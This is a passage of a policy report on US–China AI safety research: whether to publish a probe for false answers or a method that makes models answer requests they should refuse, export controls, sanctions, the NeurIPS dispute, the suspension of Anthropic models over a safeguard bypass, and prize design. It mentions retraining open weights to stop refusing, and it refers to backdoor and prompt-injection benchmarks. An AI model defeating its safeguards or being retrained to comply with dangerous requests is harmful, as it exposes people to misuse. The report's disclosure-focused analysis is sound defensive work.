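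Open weights also help people who want to misuse a model. A company that runs its own model can block a suspicious user or add a filter after discovering a problem. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without filters and cheaply retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and nobody can recall the copies. Just Security adds that a model distilled from a private one doesn't reliably inherit its safeguards. As the gap narrows, criminals will get dangerous capabilities sooner, so defenders will have less time to prepare.

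Studying a model that is already public adds little risk, but releasing a new one is a much bigger decision than publishing a paper. A research team that trains a model to misbehave for an experiment can often publish its findings without releasing the model.

### Deciding about two results

Suppose a company has developed an interpretability probe that detects false answers in its private model, and has also found a way to make several companies' models answer requests they should refuse. The company can ask the same questions about both results when deciding whether to publish them.

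| Question | Interpretability method | Way to defeat safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What could readers do with each part? | Use the probe to catch false answers; copy details of the private model | Use the explanation to build defences; use working examples to cause harm |
| Who needs it first? | Anyone who builds or studies models | Developers of the affected models |
| Would publication make it less useful? | Possibly, if test questions or alarm settings leak | No, a defence still works if people know about it |
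| Would a delay help? | Probably not | Yes, if developers can fix the weakness |
| Which reasons for secrecy would disappear if the result were flattering? | Embarrassment that the probe often fails | Embarrassment that the company's own model failed |

The last question helps identify self-interest, because a company that would publish a good score but not a bad one is protecting its reputation.

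The company should repeat the interpretability work on an open-weight model, perhaps a Chinese one, and publish that version in full with its code. Researchers in both countries could then check the method without learning how the private model works. If the company uses the probe for monitoring, it should keep the exact alarm settings and some of the test questions private. It should still publish the error rate, because developers who rely on the probe need to know if it misses, say, 20% of false answers. If the research also revealed a cheaper way to train models, the company could leave that part out.

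The company should delay publishing the way to defeat safeguards. It should first test which models are vulnerable, then tell their developers privately and set a publication date. Software security researchers often give developers 90 days' notice. The Frontier Model Forum can't reach every affected developer, so the company may have to contact Chinese developers directly or through an AI safety institute, after a legal check. Its first message should describe the weakness well enough for developers to test their own models, but leave out examples that would work against other companies' models.

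Long secrecy is risky because someone else may find the same weakness. If the chance of this is 10% a month, it is 27% over three months and 72% over a year. When the deadline passes, the company should publish how serious the weakness is, whether its own model was affected and how to defend against it. If an open-weight model is vulnerable, working examples should stay private even after the deadline, because a fix won't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

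## Checking export controls, sanctions and travel rules

American and Chinese law rarely stops researchers in the two countries from writing a paper together. The rules apply mostly to particular partners, unpublished technology and money, and a project can break them without sending anything abroad. An organiser can check them in the order they come up: who the partner is, what technology each side releases, who gets access to which model, who pays whom and who travels. The lists and licence rules change often, so a university's export-control office or a lawyer should make the final decision.

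### Who the partner is

American agencies keep several lists of foreign organisations, and the consequences differ a lot from list to list.

| List | Kept by | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Exporters need a licence to supply goods, software or technology that export rules cover |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | Treasury | Americans must freeze the organisation's property and may not do business with it |
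| Chinese military-industrial companies list | Treasury | Americans may not buy the company's securities |

The Entity List is the list AI researchers are most likely to encounter. It includes universities with military ties, such as Beihang, and AI companies such as SenseTime. In 2025 the Commerce Department added the developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has hosted international meetings on AI safety. A listing doesn't forbid Americans from talking to or publishing with these organisations, because published research falls outside export rules, but it makes almost any private exchange of software or know-how risky.

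The search should cover every post each researcher holds, as well as the owners of any company involved. The Treasury treats a company as blocked if organisations on the SDN list own half of it or more. Commerce adopted a similar ownership rule for the Entity List in September 2025 but in November suspended it for a year, so organisers need to check whether it applies again.

These lists exist because an American laboratory can't easily tell where else a partner's results go, and some listed universities do work for the Chinese military. The lists also affect people who had no part in that work. 聯合新聞網's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議* describes a doctoral student in the United States who interned at a Chinese institution before it was listed and later faced "soft" restrictions when looking for an American job.

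### Sanctions at conferences

Conferences must also obey sanctions law, and they have sometimes applied it too broadly. In May 2019 the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers because the US had added the company to its Entity List. IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had a larger dispute of this kind in 2026. Its new handbook, published on 23 March, barred submissions from organisations on the SDN list and from anyone representing or affiliated with them. The foundation that runs NeurIPS is in California and must comply with American law. In earlier years the foundation had usually dealt with sanctions case by case after accepting a paper, according to a Caixin report relayed by 聯合新聞網.

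Chinese scientific societies reacted within days, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list. Two other societies protested the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, stopped funding travel to the 2026 conference and said that papers accepted there would not count in its evaluations.

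NeurIPS apologised the same day. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, changed the link in its policy and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The original link had probably covered more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to exclude. Press reports, including The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*, named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the barred companies. The Treasury had put both on its list of military-industrial companies in 2021, but that list restricts investment, not publishing.

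The apology narrowed the restriction but did not remove it. NeurIPS still accepts papers only from "compliant" institutions and individuals, a policy it describes as consistent with those of IEEE and the computing society ACM. In April, after the handbook had been corrected, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that the backlash was still spreading through Chinese academia. Before submitting a joint paper, co-authors may want to ask the conference which list it uses and whether it checks authors before or after review. Chinese co-authors should also ask whether their employer or funder will give them credit for the paper.

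### What American rules allow researchers to release

The main American rules on exporting civilian technology, the Export Administration Regulations, cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. A professor who explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese student in Boston makes a "deemed export". Section 734.13, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes, treats this as an export to the student's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so the professor could explain the design to a Chinese citizen with a green card without a licence. For anyone else, the professor needs a licence only if sending the design to that person's country would require one.

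Two exclusions keep most academic work outside these rules. Section 734.7 excludes published information, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. It also excludes manuscripts that authors intend to publish and send to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers for that purpose. Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. This exclusion applies only if the researchers have accepted no commercial or national-security restrictions on publication.

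A project can fairly easily lose the second exclusion by accident. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information or for patentable ideas, but a general right to veto publication can bring the whole project back under export control. The exclusion covers only the research results, not the materials used to produce them. If a company lends a university its confidential training code, the code can remain subject to export rules even if the university publishes everything it learns from it.

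No American rule specifically controls model weights that are already public. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but not published weights. The government rescinded it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

### What Chinese rules cover

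China began moving toward its own controls in mid-2026. Reuters reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national-security offence. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* examines the Reuters report closely.

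On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export-controlled technology, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described this change as a proposal on 20 November. Only a registration requirement took effect in October, and it applies until the revised catalogue replaces it. Chinese exporters must register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad, or let a foreign organisation take control of them. The requirement also covers transfers that had started but were not complete on 16 October.

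The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on certain measures of capability. The training threshold has little effect so far. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models already have more than 2 trillion parameters.

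The two conditions give such different results because many Chinese models use only a small part of the network for each word they process. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters in use, times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. Take a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which it uses 95 billion at a time, and assume that its developer trains it on 30 trillion word fragments:

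6 × (95 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

This model is well below the compute threshold and well above the size threshold. A developer could avoid the size threshold by making the model slightly smaller, but it might still qualify through a top-ten ranking, and the draft doesn't specify which rankings count.

The effect on research depends mostly on the form in which the Chinese partner shares a model.

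| What the Chinese partner shares | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that anyone can already download | Exempt |
| Answers from a model that runs in China | Not controlled |
| A new open-weight release above a threshold | Licence, probably with automatic approval |
| Unpublished weights or code for a model above a threshold | Licence |
| A model above a threshold, installed on servers abroad | Licence, perhaps automatic if the Chinese provider owns the servers |

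Exporters still need a licence, even when it is granted automatically. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the rules change little for exporters today but let Beijing slow or stop transfers later. That seems right. The registration form also has a question about transfers made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

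China's Commerce Ministry says the controls are meant to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Some of the controls fit these aims, such as a ban on exporting powerful systems for generating malicious code. Those on chip design and solar panels seem much more like measures to protect Chinese industry.

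Safety research gets no general exemption. The draft restricts systems that detect AI-generated content with at least 98% accuracy, and bans exports of some verification systems at a lower threshold of 95%. It also restricts AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, which defenders need as much as attackers do. Work already in the public domain through a paper or an open-source release is exempt. Joint research that uses overseas resources may qualify for automatic approval if the technology is restricted, but not if it is prohibited.

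### Who gets access to which model

Until June 2026, American lawyers had good reason to think that using a model over the internet was not an export, because the user never sees the weights or source code. The Commerce Department had taken the same view of other cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. The order applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal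 and civil penalties.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models for everyone that day, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

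The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. Commerce had often used such letters to block chip sales to China. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia.

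The second ground fits poorly with an order that also covered users in Britain and Canada. Harvard Law Review raises the more basic objection that a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can distill the model from its answers. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have it.

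The restrictions eased in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, a week after a customer with staff in Canada sued, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

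The government had a legitimate worry, since Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled people. The order left everyone without Fable 5 for 19 days. The best-documented effect on researchers is that Anthropic's foreign employees lost legal access to their own company's newest models. No one seems to have counted the outside studies that the order interrupted.

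The order also showed that access can end suddenly, and later events showed that this can happen without a formal order. In September, IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, Washington had asked American companies to withhold models from the British testers, then reversed the request in October after British lobbying. If a close ally's official testers can lose access, a project with Chinese researchers should not depend on a single American model.

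Organisers need a list of who can access each model and how. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign staff and contractors might use a restricted model indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated system that forwards their requests. Companies' terms can also be stricter than the law. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, don't offer their models in mainland China.

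### Who pays whom

The simplest arrangement is for each side to pay its own costs. Without a Treasury licence, an American who pays an organisation on the SDN list, or accepts money from it, will usually break the law. Payments to Chinese universities that are not on the list are often legal, but they can affect an American partner's government grants.

Applicants for US federal research grants must disclose their foreign posts and funding, which lets the funder see whether they have promised the same work to someone else. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also disqualifies people who take part in "malign" foreign talent programmes, such as schemes that pay scientists to pass on American research or to hide a second job.

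The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American computer science, announced in a letter of 8 July 2026 that researchers it funds may not collaborate with organisations on Washington's restricted-party lists, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*. It planned to introduce the ban in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reports that the NSF had previously approved such work case by case and that the ban also covers the organisations' employees. This is much stricter than export control, because two researchers may be free to write a paper together under export rules but unable to do so on an NSF grant.

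Mistakes on disclosure forms have had serious consequences before. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It also led to charges against academics, many of them for failing to disclose Chinese posts or funding rather than for theft. *MIT Technology Review* counted 148 defendants by late 2021, 130 of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had been convicted. Prosecutors dropped several of the best-known academic cases, including the one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and the department ended the initiative in February 2022.

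The China Initiative's effects went well beyond the people charged under it. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities, Yu Xie and colleagues found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true figures could be lower. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied the publication records of more than 113,000 American scientists and found that, after 2018, those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues from other countries. But that study concerned investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which ran alongside the China Initiative, and it mostly covered the life sciences. Neither study isolates the effect on AI research.

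The threat behind the campaign was real, though. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. Disclosure rules do little to stop someone who steals in secret. For honest researchers, they mainly make joint work visible, and a written agreement that each partner has declared to its own university is good protection for both.

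### Who travels

A presidential proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas if they have ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. The government doesn't publish a full list of these organisations, so applicants can't always predict whether they will be refused. The proclamation doesn't cover short-term business visas, which many people use for conferences, but consular officers can still delay those for security checks. An American employer seeking an H-1B work visa for a foreign researcher must certify whether the job requires an export licence.

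China's travel limits are mostly informal and harder to confirm. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Around the same time, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026, as The Standard notes, China reportedly stopped two executives of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed its sale to Meta. These reports all concern companies, so they are weak evidence about university researchers, who may still need their employer's permission to travel.

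Organisers should send invitations months ahead and include a remote option that works in China. Travellers should take an empty laptop, because carrying controlled files across a border is an export even if nobody opens them. Meeting in a third country removes the need for an American visa, but American export law still applies to what American participants disclose, wherever they are.

### First case: a joint paper on an open-weight model

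Suppose a team at an American university and one at Tsinghua want to test a probe meant to detect false answers on a Chinese open-weight model. They plan to publish the paper, code and data.

The first check shows that one of the Tsinghua authors also holds a post at Beihang, which is on the Entity List. Export rules still allow the paper, since the teams will exchange only published material and drafts for publication. But if the American team has an NSF grant, the new ban may apply to this author as an employee of a listed organisation. The team can ask the NSF, pay for the work from another source, or continue without the author. It should not leave the Beihang post out of the paper, because that would be dishonest and would look much worse in an investigation.

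The technology itself is easy to clear. Anyone can download the model, so neither country restricts that version of it. The American exclusions for published information and fundamental research both apply as long as nobody can veto publication. China's draft is less clear about unfinished papers and code, because its exemption covers work already in the public domain. This makes no difference for a probe, which isn't on the list. If the paper were about finding software vulnerabilities, the Tsinghua team should ask its university before sending unpublished code.

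The plan would change if the model's developer offered the teams an unpublished checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training). If the model has more than 2 trillion parameters, the developer would probably have to register before licensing the checkpoint to the Americans, and would need an export licence under the draft. The teams could avoid these requirements by using only released weights, or the Tsinghua team could run the checkpoint in China and publish the results.

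Each team runs the model on its own computers and pays its own costs. One author from each side applies for a visa to present the paper, and they record a talk in case neither gets a visa.

### Second case: a Chinese visitor and an unreleased American model

Suppose an American developer invites a researcher from a Shanghai university for six months to help test a model before its release. The visitor is a Chinese citizen without a green card, and the university is not on any export control or sanctions list.

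Neither exclusion helps much here, because the model isn't public and the company will want to control what the visitor publishes about it. The answer therefore depends on how much of the model the visitor can see.

Letting the visitor only send questions and read the answers is probably not a deemed export under the older view of remote access. But Commerce took a different position in June 2026, and could do so again in a letter that takes effect the same day. The case is much clearer for access to the weights, which according to Harvard Law Review is probably a release of technology and would therefore be an export to China. The company may not need a licence for this, since the rule that would have put closed weights on the control list is gone, but it would have to rule out military-intelligence uses and check whether the accompanying code reveals controlled chip technology. Access to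 the numbers that the model computes internally, which a probe needs, falls between these two cases, and the company should get legal advice before allowing it.

Even if the law permits all this, the company has good reasons to refuse. The visitor will go home with whatever they have learned, and nobody can take it back. The company may also have told the government or its customers that only certain staff have access to unreleased models.

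A safer plan is for the visitor to write the tests and develop them on an open-weight model. An employee who is an American citizen or permanent resident then runs them on the private model and reports only the results the company has cleared for publication. The visitor can't follow up on strange answers, which often lead to the most interesting findings, but can publish the method in full and continue the work if access to the private model ends partway through the visit.

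## Running a prize open to researchers in rival states

An organiser who can't host a foreign researcher or share a private model can still offer a prize for answering a question. A funder who gives a grant chooses a team and pays for its work, whether or not the work succeeds. A prize organiser instead announces a goal and pays whoever reaches it, including people unknown in the field. Economists call grants "push" funding and prizes "pull" funding, as in *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke, 2015). Prizes are attractive between rival states because the organiser doesn't need to trust the entrants beforehand. But entrants who fail must cover their own costs, and the goal must be clear enough for judges to tell who has reached it.

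### Prizes compared with research contracts

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit Wright with the first formal treatment of how the choice among them should depend on who knows what. Researchers often know better than a sponsor what a project would cost, and a prize uses this knowledge because each team decides for itself whether to enter. A contract lets the sponsor decide how many teams work on the problem, which avoids waste if the sponsor is well informed. Sponsors usually know little about laboratories in a rival state, which favours a prize.

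The main drawback is duplicated work. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) describes a model based on Wright's in which each team fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, so the chance that at least one of *n* teams succeeds is 1 − *p*^*n*. If each team has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one solution is 88% with 20 teams and 99.5% with 50. The last 30 teams do 60% of the work but raise the chance of a solution by only about 12 percentage points.

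A prize also has to cover failed attempts. If one attempt in five succeeds and each costs $100,000, a team that cares only about money needs a prize of at least $500,000, even without competitors.

Grants have a different weakness. Funders can rarely reclaim the money, so Maurer and Scotchmer argue that researchers deliver mainly because they want the next grant. Suppose a researcher expects a $120,000 grant each year for work that costs $100,000. At a 10% discount rate, the profit on future grants is worth $200,000, more than the $100,000 the researcher could keep by not doing the work. If there is also a 50% risk each year that sanctions or a political quarrel will end the funding, the effective discount rate rises to 60% and that profit is worth only about $33,000. Most researchers have better reasons to be honest, but the threat of losing later grants is weak if those grants may never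 come.

Entrants in a prize contest have to trust the sponsor to pay. Maurer and Scotchmer suggest two ways to earn that trust. The sponsor can set a standard that a court could check, or promise to give all the prize money to the best entries, however good they are. Under a strict standard, a winner can still receive nothing. Whirlpool won a $30 million contest in the 1990s to develop an efficient refrigerator, but was not paid because it sold 200,000 units instead of the required 250,000.

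### What past AI safety prizes achieved

Several AI safety contests have accepted entries from strangers. The table compares what they awarded with the number of entries.

| Contest | Entries | Main prizes | Total awarded | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge (2022) | 197 | 32 | $274,000 | $1,390 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) | 99 | 11 | $55,000 | $560 |
| AI Alignment Awards (2023) | 118 | 7 | At most $117,000 | Under $1,000 |
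| SafeBench (2024–2025) | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 | About $2,500 |

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to give truthful answers based on information it has learned but people can't easily check. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample the center had already described. An entry could win even if the judges thought of a new counterexample that defeated it. This let the center reward progress on a problem it didn't expect anyone to solve.

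No award exceeded $20,000. The contest probably did more to introduce people to its problem, which was one of its stated purposes, than to solve it. The Alignment Research Center later built its approach around another open problem, how to formalise the assumption that things are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that the organisers offered up to $250,000 but awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. They gave no grand or second prize, mostly because the entries didn't sufficiently demonstrate real-world harm. In one winning task, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, after seeing examples in which wise bets always paid off. Larger models increasingly judged bets by their outcome,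 but GPT-4 later did well on the task. Several other trends also reversed in larger models. The winning datasets were useful because they helped researchers discover this pattern, but the reversals also mean that some of the failures were temporary.

The AI Alignment Awards covered how to keep AI systems open to correction and how to prevent them from pursuing the wrong goal in new situations. The seven main prizes ranged from $5,000 to $16,000, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*.

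SafeBench, a prize for new safety tests, has the clearest record of its winning entries being used. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used one winner, Cybench, to test models' hacking skills. The prize can't have caused that use, which came before the award. Another winner, AgentDojo, had been public since the previous year, as its co-developer notes in Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025). SafeBench partly rewarded research that others had already paid for.

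These four contests were open to foreigners mostly by default, and none was designed to span rival states. Such openness can be enough for some Chinese researchers to take part. BackdoorLLM, another SafeBench winner, has authors at Fudan University in Shanghai and at Singapore Management University.

Other recent contests offer useful models. The *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) was limited to ten university teams selected by Amazon, which competed on the security of AI coding assistants. A 2025 contest to find flaws in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss drew more than 600 entries, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. AI Singapore, a national programme, has helped run a Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs, in which teams worked on ways to defeat models' safeguards.

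### What a $1 million purse buys

Suppose an organiser offers a single prize of $1 million and 50 equally good teams enter. Each has a 2% chance of winning, so its expected return is $20,000. If a researcher costs $10,000 a month, this pays for two months of one person's time. A team that spends $100,000 on its entry will lose $80,000 on average. A team can afford much more than two months of work only if someone else already pays for its salaries and computers.

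Prizes often attract such money. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) guess that the average large prize draws private spending of 2 to 10 times its purse. In this example that would be $40,000 to $200,000 a team. They hadn't checked the underlying figures, though, and researchers may be less likely to study prizes that failed. Much of the evidence comes from contests in fields such as spaceflight, where companies and rich individuals pay for publicity. A safety contest is unlikely to attract as many sponsors. If researchers in one country have less outside funding, few of them will enter, and the organiser may mistake this for a lack of interest.

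Staged awards help with this problem. Suppose all 50 teams submit a small first result, and the best ten receive $40,000 each. The winner of the final then receives the remaining $600,000.

| | Single prize | Staged awards |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that do the full project | 50 | 10 |
| Money each receives before the full project | $0 | $40,000 |
| Expected winnings at the end | $20,000 | $60,000 |
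| Total expected return on the full project | $20,000 | $100,000 |

The expected return before the first stage is still $20,000, because each team has a one-in-five chance of reaching a final worth $100,000 on average. But a team now risks only the work on its first result, perhaps two weeks. A finalist can afford ten months of one person's time, and keeps $40,000 even if it loses.

Staging works best for problems that need sustained work. If a team has a 2% chance of success after two months and a 25% chance after ten, 50 teams competing for a single prize for two months have a 64% chance of producing at least one solution, while ten finalists working for ten months have a 94% chance. If the problem needs one clever idea and a team already has a 10% chance after two months, the 50 teams do better, with a 99.5% chance.

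Theory also supports combining fixed payments with prizes. Gallini and Scotchmer conclude that a sponsor should do this when it has to both find the most efficient teams and get them to work hard. First-stage payments require some trust, so the organiser should pay for a small working result rather than a plan.

### Designing the contest

The organiser needs a question that rivals can safely share and whose answers judges on both sides will assess in the same way. The Alignment Research Center's judges had wide discretion, which works among people who already respect them but could cause a quarrel between rival states. The RSA Factoring Challenge, in which an encryption company offered money to anyone who could factor a very large number, needed little judgement because anyone could check a solution by multiplication. If nobody won, the company gained confidence in its encryption. A prize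 for finding flaws in a meter that records training compute could work in the same way.

Entrants also need equal access to the research material. The Inverse Scaling Prize required results from GPT-3, and OpenAI doesn't offer its models in mainland China. An open-weight model avoids this problem, and free computing time helps teams with small budgets. The organizers should publish the rules in English and Chinese and state which version is binding if they differ.

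Each side should appoint the same number of judges, with a chair from a third country. The judges should score entries on their own, before any discussion and without seeing entrants' names. Suppose American judges give American entries an average of 7 out of 10 and Chinese entries 6, while Chinese judges do the reverse. Each side favours its own entries by one point, and having equal numbers of judges cancels this out. If both sides give American entries the higher score, those entries are probably better.

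A prize needs rules that stop judges from rewarding their own colleagues. The Alignment Research Center would have awarded $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky but couldn't because he was on its board, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The Inverse Scaling Prize withheld money from anyone at the organisers' institutions. Such a ban would be too broad in China, where a few institutions produce much of the frontier safety research. A better rule would have judges leave the room when the panel discusses a colleague's entry.

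Prize sponsors have long made publication a condition of payment. In 1810 France paid Nicolas Appert for a method of preserving food on condition that he publish it. In a contest between rivals, this condition ensures that both sides get the result, whichever side wins. It also helps keep the work within the exclusions from American export controls, provided the sponsor has no right to veto publication. The organiser should choose a question that is unlikely to produce anything dangerous, and should say in advance who will decide what to leave out if an entry does contain something dangerous. A winner who agrees to leave out a dangerous detail should still be paid, or entrants will have a reason to hide the danger.

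**Eligibility.** American organisers can't legally pay everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* for another contest exclude teams on US terrorist lists or subject to sanctions, and leave winners to find out whether they can legally accept the money in their own country. This is convenient for the organiser but may deter careful Chinese researchers. Organisers would do better to get legal advice in both countries and publish a summary. The rules should exclude only people the law requires them to, since an over-broad list led to the Chinese boycott of NeurIPS.

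An American government agency is a poor choice of sponsor because it has less freedom than a private foundation to decide who can win. In a robotics contest run by NIST, the American standards agency, companies could win money only if they were incorporated and mainly based in the United States.

**Anonymous entry.** Some researchers may not want their employer or government to know that they entered a foreign contest, particularly if they lose. Past contests have let entrants remain anonymous. One entrant who asked for anonymity won $10,000 in the first round of the latent knowledge contest, and another won an Inverse Scaling Prize under the name "The Floating Droid". Whoever pays the prize must still know the winner's identity to check sanctions lists. A trustee in a third country could hold the names and reveal them only to the payer. Winners would still have to declare the money to their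 university or funder.

**Payment.** The organiser should deposit the whole purse with a bank or trustee before the contest opens. The Inverse Scaling Prize lost its original funder, the FTX Future Fund, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed in November 2022, days after entries closed. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had taken over the funding by the following March, with a grant of $49,500. Foreign entrants might have suspected an organiser in this position of looking for excuses not to pay.

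The organiser should also promise a minimum payout, because a panel that keeps most of the prize money may look dishonest even if it follows the rules. How to divide the money depends on whether there will be another contest. Kudymowa and colleagues found some evidence that a single large prize produces more original work in a one-off contest, but that in repeated contests it discourages losers from trying hard the next time.

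Recognition may matter more than money. In one review, most of the studies found that medals were a stronger incentive than cash, though they covered very different kinds of contest, including agricultural shows in Victorian England. A medal from scientific academies in both countries could therefore be a stronger incentive than a larger cash prize. Publicity and administration are expensive. An expert quoted in the review warns that a $50,000 prize can cost $500,000 or more to run.

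### Signs that a prize is failing

Entrants may exploit the scoring rule. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, someone could have swapped the answers to a set of easy true-or-false questions. Larger models would then have appeared to do worse because they got more of the questions right. The organisers therefore paid people to check the answers, and tested entries on private models that the entrants couldn't use. For a $1 million coding prize in 2025, the organiser collected the test questions only after entries had closed (Konwinski, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). The clearest warning sign is an entry scoring much lower on new questions than on public ones.

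A contest can also attract few entrants from one side. The organiser should record how many people from each country register, submit an entry, pass the legal checks and win. If many Chinese teams register but few submit, they may lack access to models or computing power. If few register, researchers there may not have heard of the prize or may not trust it. Falling numbers are another bad sign. An earlier AI Alignment Prize received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, and the organisers partly blamed a lack of prestige.

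The hardest failure to notice is that nobody builds on the winning work. A year or two after the awards, the organiser should check whether laboratories in both countries are using the winning entries, and compare their use with that of entries that narrowly lost. If both groups are used equally, the prize probably added little beyond the money. Citations from only the winner's own country suggest that the result hasn't reached researchers in the other.

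Contact between researchers is another result worth measuring. One study, reviewed by Kudymowa and colleagues, compared participants in a 2005 American contest for self-driving vehicles with similar researchers who had not taken part. Over the following decade, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors a year. A prize that encourages mixed teams might similarly increase co-authorship between researchers in rival states, though nobody seems to have tested this.

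Winning work often goes unused because its authors have no money to maintain the software or adapt it to new models. Che, Iossa and Rey find in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* that combining a cash prize with a contract to implement the idea can be the best way to buy an innovation. An organiser could therefore set aside part of the budget to pay a team from each country to develop the winning result together.

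## Funding shared research and tracking whether pledges are paid

A prize pays only once there is a result, so most research also needs a funder who pays for the work itself. Governments, companies and foundations in several countries already fund safety research together. Their announcements can be hard to interpret, though, because a headline sum may be money promised, under contract or already received by researchers.

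### Forms of shared funding

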